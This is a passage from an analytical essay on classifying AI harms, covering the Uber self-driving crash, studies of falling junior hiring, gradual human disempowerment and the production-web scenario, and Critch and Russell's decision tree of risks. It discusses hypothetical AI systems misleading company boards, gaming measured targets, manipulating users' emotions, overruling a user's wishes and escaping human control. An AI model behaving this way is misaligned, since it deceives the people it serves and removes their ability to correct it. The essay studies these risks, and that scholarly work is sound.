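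The car had two systems that could brake in an emergency. Volvo's system switched off whenever Uber's was driving. Both companies told investigators that the two were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way of choosing between conflicting commands. Uber's system could brake fairly hard, but when it detected an emergency it waited one second before braking. If it could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, it sounded an alert and slowed the car only gradually. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. The earlier account was right that the engineers worried about needless braking, but they had not simply turned off a brake for the sake of appearances.

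Commentators who blamed the car's perception were partly right, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe also played down their explanation. Uber's system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

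*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* also wrongly reports that a passenger died. The operator was the only person in the car and was unhurt.

#### Applying the four criteria

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone was distracting her. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before. But if "proximate cause" literally means the last step before the crash, that step came after she had looked away, when the software detected the emergency and held off braking. Even the simplest criterion can therefore identify either a human or a technical cause.

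The counterfactual criterion gives too many answers. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own braking system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its later software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed ideal sensors, but both sets of simulations indicate that a single change to the car would probably have saved her life, so her death, considered alone, was not structural.

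The answer changes if we ask about crashes of this kind. In the autumn of 2017, Uber went from two operators per car to one, which let it put more test cars on the road. It filmed its operators but rarely checked the footage. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking the rule on phones. Replacing the operator in Tempe with a colleague would have prevented that crash, but a driver who must constantly supervise a car that almost never needs help will sooner or later look away. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, and it attributed Uber's failure to guard against it to an inadequate safety culture. It also counted Arizona's weak oversight of testing as a contributing factor.

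The decision to use one operator is better evidence for the structural perspective than Zwetsloot and Dafoe had, because it shows the trade-off between safety and speed without anyone having to guess what the engineers felt. They relied on accounts that engineers felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. That may well be true, and it would help to explain the safety culture, but the NTSB's statement of probable cause does not explain what made the culture inadequate. The decision also moves some of the responsibility from the engineers to whoever made it, which matters for placing each of them on the ladder of intent.

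The location of the harm is the least informative criterion here. A car hit a person, so sorting by location would class the harm as technological and leave out the staffing, the supervision and the state of Arizona.

The remedies were both technical and social. Uber removed the one-second delay, changed the software to record an object's movements, restored the second operator and set up a safety department. It also worked with Volvo to solve the radar problem before resuming testing nine months later, at no more than 25 mph. That suggests the two systems had been incompatible mainly because nobody had made the work a priority. The NTSB recommended that federal regulators require safety assessments and that Arizona require companies to apply before testing. The strip between the carriageways had a decorative brick path that looked like a place to cross, and the city of Tempe replaced it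 with rocks. The remedy criterion is useful for listing things to fix, but not for deciding whether the crash was technical or social.

### Whether the line exists at all

One fault in Uber's software is especially hard to classify as technical or social, because it was a false assumption about people's behavior built into the code. The designers had not allowed for people who cross the road away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

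In their 2019 paper on machine learning, *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues call a general form of this mistake the framing trap. A developer might test whether a program that scores defendants for their risk of reoffending treats two groups equally. But judges decide how to use the scores, and may follow them for some defendants and ignore them for others. The court's decisions can then be unfair even if the scores are fair. Selbst and colleagues conclude that the system to examine includes the people and institutions around the program.

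This moves the line between technology and society outwards. Uber's system would include the operator and the supervisor who should have checked the footage, so the operator's distraction would be a failure of the system rather than an outside event. It is hard to know where to stop, since the operator's phone and the television show are also connected to the crash. A reasonable limit is to include everyone whose behaviour the design relies on. Uber relied on its operator to brake and, without good reason, on pedestrians to use crosswalks.

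In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Langdon Winner argued that a technical design can settle a political question. His most famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways, which the planner Robert Moses allegedly built to keep out buses and the poor and Black people who depended on them. Bernward Joerges later objected that the parkways' rules excluded buses anyway, so the example is doubtful.

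Winner's account of the mechanical tomato harvester in California describes a social harm that nobody planned. The machines cost more than $50,000 each and suited only large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600, and by the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. The harm appeared in the labour market and the countryside, but it followed from the machine's size and price. A smaller, cheaper harvester might have left many more farms in business. If Winner is right, a harm that appears in society can still result from a technology's design, and engineers can't dismiss it as someone else's responsibility.

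Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker (1984) argued the other way in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*. They studied the high-wheeled bicycle of the 19th century, which athletic young men admired because it was fast and daring, but which many women and older men considered unsafe. They concluded that social groups decide what problem an artefact is supposed to solve and whether it works, and that a design looks inevitable only after these groups have stopped disagreeing.

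This complicates the definition of an unintended social effect, which requires a system that "works roughly as designed". A chatbot that people enjoy and return to works well by the standards of the company's sales staff and badly by those of a psychiatrist. Somebody has to choose whose standard counts before we can say that the technology worked and society suffered. Winner complained in a later essay that this approach paid too little attention to what technologies do once people have adopted them, and to groups that had no say in the design. The complaint is fair, because high bicycles could injure people who had taken no part in the debate about what the bicycles meant.

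Peter-Paul Verbeek argues in *Obstetric Ultrasound and the Technological Mediation of Morality* (2008) that technologies help to shape how people perceive the things they respond to, so society's response to a technology is not independent of it. An ultrasound scan presents a fetus as a separate individual and a possible patient. It can also reveal a raised risk of a disorder, which gives the parents a decision they would not otherwise have faced. Once the scan is available, refusing it is a decision too.

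Similarly, a car that had driven its operator round the same route dozens of times without incident may have made the road seem not to need watching. People who described a flattering chatbot as objective were also responding to an impression that the product had helped to create. If Verbeek is right, we can't describe the technology separately from society's response to it, and proximate cause is a poor guide whenever the last step before the harm is somebody's perception.

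The line can still be useful, but these arguments show that the choice of criterion should depend on why someone is drawing it. An engineer looking for a fault should probably use a wide boundary and the counterfactual criterion, while the remedy criterion is more useful to a transport ministry that has to decide quickly what to do.

### The missing jobs of young workers

Employment is a harder test, because economists disagree about whether AI caused the harm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month. They ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and divided the ranking into five groups.

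Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110 for every 100 workers at the start). Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%. The fall came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

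*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) attributes much of the fall in junior hiring to working from home. It uses 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Between occupations two standard deviations apart in either exposure to AI or suitability for home working, each factor taken alone predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When both factors are included in the same calculation, the effect of home working remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and often can't be distinguished from zero.

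Their explanation is that junior employees need supervision and learn from the people around them, and both are harder at a distance. A firm whose senior staff work from home therefore gets less out of hiring a beginner. To check this, they looked at firms and regions that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022, and found that these also went on to hire fewer juniors.

#### Why the two studies disagree

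The two explanations are hard to separate because they mostly apply to the same jobs. Software developers rank near the top for both AI exposure and home working, and electricians rank near the bottom for both. Across occupations, the rank correlation between the two is 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested rival explanations in their data by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell behind, in percentage points, after they adjusted for other differences between occupations.

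| Adjusted for | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Home working, on Lambert and Schindler's measure | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Home working explains little of the gap in these data, but education explains half or more of it. With all three adjustments, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. The adjustment for education is difficult to interpret. If the pandemic left graduates less well prepared, the adjustment rightly removes an effect unrelated to AI. But if AI is best at exactly what people learn in formal education, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect.

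Brynjolfsson and colleagues also repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They concluded that the studies' results differ mainly because of the data. Lambert and Schindler used online CVs and judged who was junior by position and work history, while the payroll records give ages. A 40-year-old who changes career could therefore count as junior in the CV data but not in the payroll data.

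The timing gives some support to home working as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that the relative decline began in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that jobs exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic, then fell back to roughly their 2018 and 2019 levels by November 2022. If young workers were only losing what they had gained in the boom, their decline should have stopped there, but it continued for more than three years. This is evidence against a temporary shock, but not against home working, which has also lasted.

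The best evidence that AI caused the decline in young people's employment is that the decline is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to carry out tasks outright. Employment did not fall in the same way where people use it mainly to help with their work, and remote work does not obviously explain that difference. However, the usage figures come from one company's model, Claude. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes contrary evidence from the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work and no consistent negative effect of AI exposure.

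The 19% therefore does not measure what AI has done to young workers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that it does. It may not describe the whole country either. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in their sample but 2.2 points in a national survey, where the margin of error includes zero. AI and remote work probably both contributed to the gap, and their effects may have interacted. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that a machine could read, which made them easier to automate. If so, dividing the gap between the two causes raises the same problem as asking what share of risk is structural.

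#### What the criteria add

On either explanation, the last step before the harm is a manager's decision not to hire a graduate. One firm hiring more graduates would barely change the total, and if one AI company withdrew its model, employers could buy another. The harm appears in the labour market, where no particular 23-year-old can identify the job she would have had. Proximate cause, the counterfactual and location therefore all place the harm in society, whichever study is right. They cannot establish whether AI caused it, so other evidence must show that it did before the harm can be placed in the third category.

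"Society" is also an odd name for the alternative, because working from home depends on laptops, video calls and shared documents. The dispute is therefore between two technologies and the ways employers have organised work around them.

Only the remedy criterion separates the explanations. Lambert and Schindler are optimistic about their result because managers can learn to train beginners in a hybrid office, whereas they think AI would call for more dramatic policies. The University of Warwick's *New research shows that remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* likewise calls for redesigning hybrid work. A firm might take on a trainee analyst again if she could spend two days a week beside an experienced colleague. That would help her much less if the firm had stopped hiring because a model now writes the reports that trainees used to write. A government that can't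 wait for economists to settle the cause could pay part of the cost of training new starters. This would make them more attractive to employers in both cases, though some of the money would go to firms that were going to hire them anyway.

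## Gradual loss of human influence: social change or loss of control

If AI replaced most workers, people would lose influence as well as wages, because employers and governments would no longer need them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose its say over the future in this way even if nobody intended it and no AI system sought power. A port that can no longer unload ships without its AI system has the same problem on a small scale. The scenario is both an unintended social effect and a loss of control, since it begins with social change and ends with people unable to stop what is happening.

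### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the claim that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though with many exceptions. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also have a reason to serve people because they depend on human labour and thought. A government that needs healthy soldiers and educated taxpayers has a reason to pay for hospitals and schools, even if its leaders don't care about anyone's welfare. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than votes or boycotts, and that we overlook it because we have never seen a society without it.

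AI could remove institutions' dependence on people. For example, a strike achieves nothing against an employer with no human staff. AI systems might also act on an institution's existing bad incentives more effectively than people do, so a company that profits from addictive games could make them more addictive.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% for over a century. People therefore provide most of the demand and much of the supply. Competition could change this quickly, because firms that insist on human oversight may lose to firms that don't. Students and employers might also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which would speed up the replacement of human workers.

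People could grow richer while losing influence. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 while labour's share falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages rise from 60 to 100, but the other 900 goes elsewhere, and workers have far less influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not prove that workers were safe.

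In culture, the safeguard has always been that harmful ideas need people to spread them, and that communities that adopt ruinous ones tend to fail. That safeguard disappears if AI systems can create ideas and pass them on among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models, though the actual harm was small.

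States need citizens to pay taxes and serve as officials and soldiers, and citizens can refuse. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to countries funded by oil revenue, whose governments depend less on their citizens. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, so strong institutions may survive a change in how the state is funded. But Norway still needs its citizens to serve as officials and soldiers, and a heavily automated state might not need people in these roles.

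We normally expect states to restrain companies and voters to restrain states, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between institutions can also do harm, as when the tobacco industry spent decades shaping policy and public attitudes. Fixing a problem in one institution can also weaken people's influence over another. For example, if a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but leaves citizens relying for money on a state that no longer depends on them. As the economy, culture and the state gradually stop serving people's interests, each makes the others harder to correct.

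### The production web

In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) had already told a story that begins with helpful office software and ends, through competition, in a threat to human survival. The table divides the story into stages and shows who could have refused at each one.

| Stage | What changes | Who could have refused |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Software reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends decisions | Any manager, at little cost |
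| Delegation | Managers let the software direct their staff, and it replaces some managers and chief executives | Any manager or board, at the risk of falling behind |
| Competition | Software and robots can do almost any job more cheaply, and firms that keep human workers fail | No single firm that wanted to survive, but governments could have bound every firm |
| Closed loop | Automated firms in construction, utilities, freight, manufacturing and other industries supply one another without outside help | Governments acting together, though goods are cheap and few people see a reason to act |
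| Opacity | Auditors learn little from the firms' records, and boards can't tell whether the firms still serve people | Boards, in law, but they lack the knowledge to use their authority |
| Dependence | The firms use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and people need their products to live | Humanity as a whole, at the price of decades of hardship and possibly famine or war |

Nobody seizes power at any stage. A firm loses its practical freedom at the competition stage, when refusing to automate would put it out of business. Humanity loses its freedom later, when people still depend on automated firms that no longer need them. Governments could have acted between these two points, and Critch and Russell's analysis includes people's failure to agree on when and how much to slow down.

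Critch and Russell also describe a real event with some of the same features. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and took more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage, so the crash is evidence that systems can together cause harm that nobody planned, but not that such harm becomes irreversible.

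The story is less clear about whether each system did what its owner wanted. The software learned its aims by imitating business leaders, who wanted a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, so in a sense the owners got what they had asked for. But the boards eventually wonder whether the companies are "merely appeasing humanity". The software was misaligned if a board asked it about the danger and got a misleading answer, but it may have been perfectly obedient if nobody asked.

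This uncertainty affects the classification. The story may never count as a loss of control under the broad definition, because the software might do only what people authorised. The dependence stage would still count for Bengio and colleagues, since people could regain control only by giving up an enormous amount, if at all. Chin calls scenarios of this type "gradual loss of control" and classes them as unintentional and involving many agents. Grey and Segerie put the gradual undermining of human agency under systemic risks. Critch and Russell put their own story in a third category, diffusion of responsibility.

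### Slow damage and sudden collapse

In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Paul Christiano warned that machine learning will increase our ability to "get what we can measure", a warning Kulveit and colleagues quote. If a ministry pays for AI tutors according to exam results, for example, marks could rise every year while pupils understand less. Christiano thought that failures of this kind could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

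He also thought that training might produce patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, come to dominate a system and cause sudden breakdowns. That would be a loss of control. The tutors are harder to classify because they harm pupils gradually and disobey no one, yet their training rewarded something the ministry did not really want.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive existential risks, which arrive as abrupt disasters, from accumulative ones. In an accumulative disaster, less severe harms weaken a society until a further event causes an irreversible collapse. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises Kasirzadeh's main scenario, which combines manipulation, security threats, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

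Several of those harms could be deliberate, so an accumulative disaster may consist largely of misuse. Kasirzadeh distinguishes disasters by how they unfold, regardless of intent. Her scenario ends in a collapse that everyone would notice, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the economy might appear to thrive while people lost their influence over it.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that harms such as disinformation, unemployment and easier access to weapons could together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. Bales assumes that people and their institutions still hold power, and that no AI system has unlimited ambitions. Under these assumptions, a catastrophe could build up without any system escaping control. Bales does not argue for the assumptions, and claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study.

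### Would aligned systems warn people?

Some critics think the scenario requires misaligned AI, because aligned systems would warn their users or defend them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, concludes that the most convincing versions of the scenario either depend on misalignment or leave a small group of people in charge.

The critic who wrote the notes accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people will still own capital. In the invented economy, the 900 that does not go to workers would go to human shareholders, who could have AI invest it for them. If AI systems earned their own money, governments could tax it heavily. Most people might still lose their economic power, since a small fraction of people own most of the capital, but that is different from everyone losing it.

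The same critic doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would let themselves lose power if truthful assistants were warning them. The notes include a guess, not based on any calculation, that everyone losing power despite good alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another critic argued that people's selfishness would protect them. Shareholders, board members and officials want to keep their power, so they would ask AI how a proposed change would affect them and reject it if the AI predicted a bad outcome for them. Another participant said that Christiano has argued that AI chief executives aligned with their shareholders would recognise a long-term danger to people and coordinate to avoid it.

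#### When a warning isn't enough

A good warning doesn't help people who would each lose money by acting on it. Suppose 20 shipping companies each gain $10 million by removing the last people from their decisions, and each removal eventually costs every one of the 20 owners $2 million. An owner who automates gains $10 million and loses $2 million from that choice, whatever the others do. If all 20 automate, each gains $10 million and loses $40 million. Even if loyal AI advisers explained this to every owner, each would still have a reason to automate unless all of them could agree to stop.

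One of the paper's authors conceded in the discussion that aligned AI might be enough if coordination is easy. If it is hard, he feared, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open". The critical notes give three reasons for more hope: only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with one another repeatedly, and AI could help them negotiate. That seems a fairly good answer for two or three parties, but it is weaker for 20. The strongest version of the scenario in the same notes assumes about 20 leading AI companies and several rival groups of countries.

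It also matters whom the systems obey. Another of the paper's authors replied that institutions, rather than individuals, mostly develop and deploy AI, and that chief executives and prime ministers often serve their institutions more than they direct them. A ministry's system might protect the ministry's budget against the minister who is supposed to control it. The critic did not believe that very powerful people would wait until their organisations had deluded them before asking for advice.

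Some people may not want advice. Suppose a mayor tells her AI assistant never to bring her long-range forecasts, because they upset her and she has an election to win. An obedient assistant would withhold them. One participant in the discussion argued that someone can end up miserable or dead even though an AI followed his preferences, because what he wants today conflicts with what he wants for the future. An assistant that gave the mayor the forecasts anyway would be wiser, but it would overrule her.

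Much of this dispute therefore depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned system serves people's considered, long-term interests, it should at least try to prevent a gradual loss of human influence, so such a loss suggests that the systems were misaligned. If an aligned system does what its user asks, people can collectively lose their influence even when every system is aligned. The control test concerns what people authorised, so it fits this narrower meaning. Under that test, an obedient system that does not disclose a danger has not escaped control.

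A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claims that corrigibility, at least in a strict sense, would solve the problem. A corrigible system is roughly one that lets people correct it or switch it off. This would help against a system that resists correction. It would help much less at the port, where staff can switch the system off at any time but can't unload the ships afterwards.

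#### If a few people stay in charge

The critical notes distinguish gradual concentration of power from a coup because the winners may simply let competition take its course. That makes the intent test hard to apply. An owner has oblique intent if he carries on knowing that his company's growth will leave everyone else powerless, but he may be negligent at most if he has never thought about it.

One of the paper's authors added that the more slowly things change, the harder it is to distinguish a selfish grab for power from an effort to keep up with competitors. He asked whether starting a company or a political party should count as a power grab. It usually shouldn't, because rivals and voters can push back, but people would be losing that ability in this scenario.

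### Whether people would resist

Jedlička objects that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes the danger worse. In both accounts, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But people might form political movements against AI, and countries might adopt it at different speeds, which could slow or reverse the trend.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and shut it down before it had any effect. That explains only why resistance would fail late in the process. Protesters have considerable power while governments still need human police officers and companies still need human engineers, and Kulveit and colleagues say less about why protesters would not use it.

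Resistance could also be dangerous. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people's expectations of advanced AI, perhaps before the technology arrives. The mechanism resembles a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail.

The notes on gradual disempowerment suggest leaving much of the work until later, because people will have time to understand a slow problem and better AI to help solve it. Kulveit and colleagues worry that the process would damage the means of correcting it. In the production web, waiting is reasonable at the advice stage but disastrous by the time the loop has closed, and it is hard to tell when the first stage has turned into the second.

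### Measuring the drift

Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures of human influence but report no results for most of them. For the economy, they suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they would measure how much widely consumed content comes from people and how common close relationships with AI are. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of legislation and AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces.

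These statistics would be useful, but none measures influence directly. Laws were hard to read long before AI, so their complexity could increase for other reasons. Labour's share of GDP could fall while people kept control through their shares and votes. A company might let AI make 90% of its decisions and still have a board that could overrule any of them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a settled way to distinguish AI that extends people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence.

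Total employment was still growing in the payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, which is evidence that the process has not gone far in the American labour market. That growth is weak evidence about the future, particularly if wages and jobs can remain strong until shortly before they collapse.

Probability estimates differ in size and in the outcomes they cover. Kulveit and colleagues quote Andrew Critch's 2024 estimate of a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. A participant in the online discussion estimated about a 40% chance of a broader outcome that includes extreme concentration of power and the loss of democracy. Both figures are personal judgements, and averaging them would not produce a measurement.

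### What an observer would need to know

Anyone classifying such an outcome would first need records of what people told the systems to do and what the systems did. The records would have to include the systems' advice, since a system can stay within its permissions and still mislead its user. Investigators could examine these records early on if companies kept them and people could still understand them.

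The observer would also need to know whether people could take back the decisions they had handed to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it. Handing decisions to AI does not by itself meet this definition, because people may keep the right to overrule the system and the means to replace it. According to the critical notes, handing decisions to well-aligned AI could even give people more effective control over what happens to them.

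| What the observer finds | Classification | When anyone could know |
|---|---|---|
| Systems misled people or exceeded their instructions, and people can't readily stop them | Loss of control | Once investigators have reliable records and attempts to stop the systems have failed |
| Systems obeyed, but people can't take back the decisions they handed over | Unintended social effect on the broad definition of loss of control; loss of control for Bengio and colleagues if recovery is extremely costly or impossible | After a serious attempt to take decisions back has failed |
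| Systems obeyed, and people could take decisions back but prefer not to | Delegation, which may do no harm | After a trial has succeeded |
| A few people still direct the systems and everyone else has lost influence | Misuse if those people sought the result or knowingly chose it; otherwise an unintended social effect | Once investigators know who can change the instructions and what those people knew |

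Asking people whether they are content would not settle whether a gradual loss of human influence is social change or loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want, so a population that grew up with AI making most decisions might see nothing wrong. Its members might be right, or they might never have heard a serious case for the alternative. An observer would have to find out whether they could still hear that case and act on it.

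Nobody could confirm that a loss of influence was permanent while people were still trying to reverse it, because a failed attempt in 2040 would not prove that another in 2060 would fail. But people can test their ability to recover long before then. A government could run one department without AI for a month and record what broke. The port could run a similar test this week by asking its staff to plan a day's unloading themselves.

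## Sorting by decision tree and by coding scheme

Two people could agree on every fact about the port and still classify its dependence on AI differently, because they asked different questions or asked the same ones in a different order. Writing the questions down at least makes the disagreement visible. Critch and Russell arranged their questions as a decision tree, in which each answer leads to a label or to the next question. Other researchers use a coding scheme, a set of labels with written definitions, which readers use to classify each case.

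### Five questions and six types

Safety engineers use fault trees to check that they have covered every way a system could fail. Critch and Russell adapted the method to harm that AI does to a whole society or a very large number of people, so a single patient given the wrong dose falls outside it. All five questions in their decision tree are about the people who created the technology.

| Question | If no | If yes |
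|---|---|---|
| 1. Is one unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating it? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Do the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Go to question 3 |
| 3. Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | Go to question 4 |
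| 4. Do they intend it to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference | Go to question 5 |
| 5. Are they mainly state actors? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation | Type 6: state weaponisation |

The production web is one of their stories for Type 1. For Type 2, they describe a chatbot that helps people talk about stress. In a six-month trial, users report a large benefit and almost never regret using it. The makers then release a free version that anyone can run offline, and more than half of people aged 20 to 30 become regular users.

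The chatbot often advises people to distance themselves from whatever is causing their stress. One person who hears this might think about quitting a job and then forget the idea. But the trial had not included whole groups of friends, who take the advice much more seriously when they all get it. They leave their jobs or colleges together, and unemployment rises.

The chatbot is Type 2 because one team made it and did not expect a major impact. The type depends on who made it and what they expected or intended, so a 24-year-old who resigns on its advice might have the same conversation under all six types. It would be Type 1 if hundreds of volunteers had each contributed a piece and nobody was in charge. It would be Type 3 if a company had meant to reach most young adults and expected the chatbot to make them happier, and Type 4 if the company had foreseen the resignations and released it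 anyway because it was popular. It would be Type 5 if a gang had built it to talk people out of their jobs and recruit them for fraud, and Type 6 if an intelligence service had built it to weaken a rival's economy.

### When the developer finds out

The type can also change over time. Suppose the team releases an update every year. In the first year it considers the chatbot a small project, so any harm is Type 2. By the second year it knows that half of young adults use the chatbot, but it still believes they are better off, so harm from that year's update is Type 3. In the third year, a survey shows that resignations cluster among friends who use the chatbot. If the team then releases another update with the same advice, harm from that update is Type 4.

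Critch and Russell do not specify when the creators' expectations count. A sensible rule is to use what the creators expected when they last had a chance to prevent the harm. The team can't recall copies of the chatbot it has already given out, because people can run them offline. If the team withdraws the chatbot as soon as it sees the survey, harm from those copies should stay in Type 2 or Type 3.

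The name of Type 4 is too harsh for some of the cases it covers. A company that expects its model to be dangerous, warns the public and spends heavily on safeguards gets the same four answers in the decision tree as one that ignores the danger, though only the second is indifferent. Asking whether the creators took reasonable care would separate the two, much as the ladder of intent distinguishes among people who knew of a risk.

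It is also unclear who counts as a creator. If GTG-1002 had done enough damage to qualify and Anthropic counted as the creator, the attack would be Type 4, since the company knew of the risk and did not want the harm. If the creator were instead the Chinese group, which built the framework that gave Claude its tasks, the attack would be Type 6. Critch and Russell seem to prefer the second approach, because their discussion of criminal weaponisation includes people who convert delivery drones to carry explosives. But someone who only types requests into a chatbot, as Grok's users did, has created very little.

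### Why covering every case is not enough

Each yes or no in the tree leads to another question or to a type, so every society-wide harm should end up in one of the six types, but only if the questions have answers. Questions 2 to 5 assume that the creators share expectations and intentions, which may be untrue when many groups build systems that interact. In the flash crash of 2010, for example, the creators of the trading programs had no single shared expectation.

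For this reason, Critch and Russell say that an earlier scheme, Roman Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, was not exhaustive. Their first question separates out cases without a unified creator before any question about what the creator wanted. They call Type 1 a hedge because it covers cases that Types 2 to 6 might miss.

They also warn that an exhaustive taxonomy can be useless. For example, someone could sort harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. Every harm would fit exactly one category, but nobody would learn anything from the sorting. They consider a taxonomy useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

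By that standard, the tree does fairly well. Type 2 led them to propose that a system should become more cautious as the number of copies grows. A chatbot can safely send one person to Central Park for lunch, but a million copies giving the same advice would overcrowd the park. For Type 3, they describe an email assistant that learns to make its users anxious, because nervous people accept more of its suggestions. The company measured only how much people used the assistant, and later regretted not also asking them how they felt about their email.

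The Type 4 story has a similar mechanism. A company's automated testing finds that the company can gain users by causing problems between people that only its own tools can solve. Some employees complain, and one of them arranges an outside audit, but nobody can interpret the testing system well enough to prove anything. An engineer might repair the two products in the same way. The difference in type mainly helps a regulator, who can expect the first company to welcome the repair and the second to resist it.

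People may still disagree about where a case belongs. In one Type 1 story, scientists release a free algorithm that predicts whether someone is likely to be arrested. Employers use it to reject applicants, some of them steal because they can't find work, and their arrests make the predictions look correct. The scientists seem about as accountable for their algorithm as the team that released the free chatbot, yet the chatbot story is Type 2. The confusion arises because the tree's first question is about who created the technology, while the description of Type 1 also covers who used it. Critch and Russell did not test whether other people would use the tree in the same way.

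### Coding risks by entity, intent and timing

The largest attempt to sort AI risks by cause is a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,725 descriptions of risks from 74 documents that classify them. They coded each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system caused it), intent (whether the harm was an expected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (whether it arose before or after deployment). They adapted the scheme from Yampolskiy's and made it exhaustive by adding the option "other" to each factor.

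They coded 1,480 of the risks, or 86%. Of the remaining 245, 136 had too little information and 87 did not meet their definition of a risk. One of those 87 was regulation, listed without an explanation of how it could do harm. The table shows the share of the coded risks in each cell.

| Timing and entity | Intentional | Unintentional | Other intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment, human | 2% | 3% | Under 2% |
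| Before deployment, AI | Under 2% | 2% | Under 2% |
| Before deployment, other | Under 2% | Under 2% | Under 2% |
| After deployment, human | 18% | 4% | 3% |
| After deployment, AI | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| After deployment, other | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Other timing, human | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Other timing, AI | 3% | 4% | 3% |
| Other timing, other | Under 2% | 2% | 8% |

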